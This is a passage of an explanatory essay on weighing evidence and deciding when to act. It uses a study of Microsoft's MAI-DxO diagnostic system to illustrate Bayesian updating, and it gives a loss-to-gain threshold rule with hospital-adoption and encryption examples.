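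The emergency cases are a useful second check because they came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of hospital records that researchers must apply to use, so a language model is less likely to have seen them. The system's lead was smaller on these cases but still large. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes an earlier study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) says that the model was o1, which is much older than those Microsoft used, and that the study included real emergency cases.

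Simulated cases are also tidier than real ones, in which patients may forget which pills they take or leave before a blood test. The journal chooses puzzling cases, whereas most people who visit a general doctor have common conditions. A system that does well on rare diseases might order too many tests for people with a cold. EconoTimes notes that the study did not measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients, and that its cost figures were estimates rather than savings in a real hospital.

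How much the study should change a reader's mind depends on the claim. Suppose the reader thought there was a 30% chance that MAI-DxO would diagnose new hospital patients better than a general doctor working alone. If that claim is true, the chance of the published result was perhaps 90%. If it is false, remembered cases and tidy records might still have produced such a result 30% of the time. The result is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the reader's probability from 30% to 56%.

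The result should raise a reader's confidence that patients would be healthier by a smaller amount. A system could diagnose better without helping anyone, for example if doctors ignored its advice or the extra diseases it found were untreatable. If the result was 90% likely when this claim is true and 60% likely when it is false, a reader who was 20% confident in the claim should become only 27% confident. Readers who choose different numbers can see where they disagree by writing them down.

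A third claim concerns what caused the improvement. IT之家 reports that, according to the study's data, much of it came from stronger underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best, and that Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors added to it. A hospital should therefore also test one of those models without the panel before paying extra for the panel.

Microsoft plans the next test with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes says that patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors, but Microsoft has given no start date. Using real patients will deal with much of the worry about realism, and new patients can't be in the training data. However, the records in MIMIC-IV-ED come from the same hospital, so a good result there won't show that the system works elsewhere. Measuring the benefit to patients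 would take a further trial that randomly assigns some of them to doctors who use the system. Microsoft could make either study more convincing by announcing beforehand what result it would count as a failure.

### When to act on a claim

A probability doesn't determine what to do by itself, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. If it is true, acting on it brings a gain, which is also what people lose by wrongly rejecting it. If it is false, acting on it causes a loss. Acting is worthwhile on average if *p* × gain is greater than (1 − *p*) × loss. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

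act if *p* is greater than loss ÷ (loss + gain)

A hospital considering MAI-DxO might face these choices. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of loss to gain matters:

| Decision | Loss if the system is no better than a doctor | Gain if it is better | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a supervised trial | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Let doctors use it for second opinions | 3 | 2 | 60% |
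| Let it diagnose patients without a doctor | 19 | 1 | 95% |

At 56%, the hospital should run the trial but not yet use the system for second opinions or let it work without a doctor. If the trial then gives a good result with a likelihood ratio of 8, the probability rises to 91%, which is enough for second opinions but not for letting the system work without a doctor. The hospital doesn't have to decide once and for all whether the system works. A cheap test is often worth running on a claim that is probably false, if success would be valuable.

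Sometimes it makes sense to act on a claim that one thinks is almost certainly false. Suppose a company hears that somebody may soon be able to break its encryption. Replacing the encryption now would cost £1 million, and a successful attack on the old system would cost £50 million, so the company should replace it if the warning has more than a 2% chance of being true. Managers who put the chance at 3% should therefore replace the encryption, and they should tell their customers that they still think the warning is almost certainly false.
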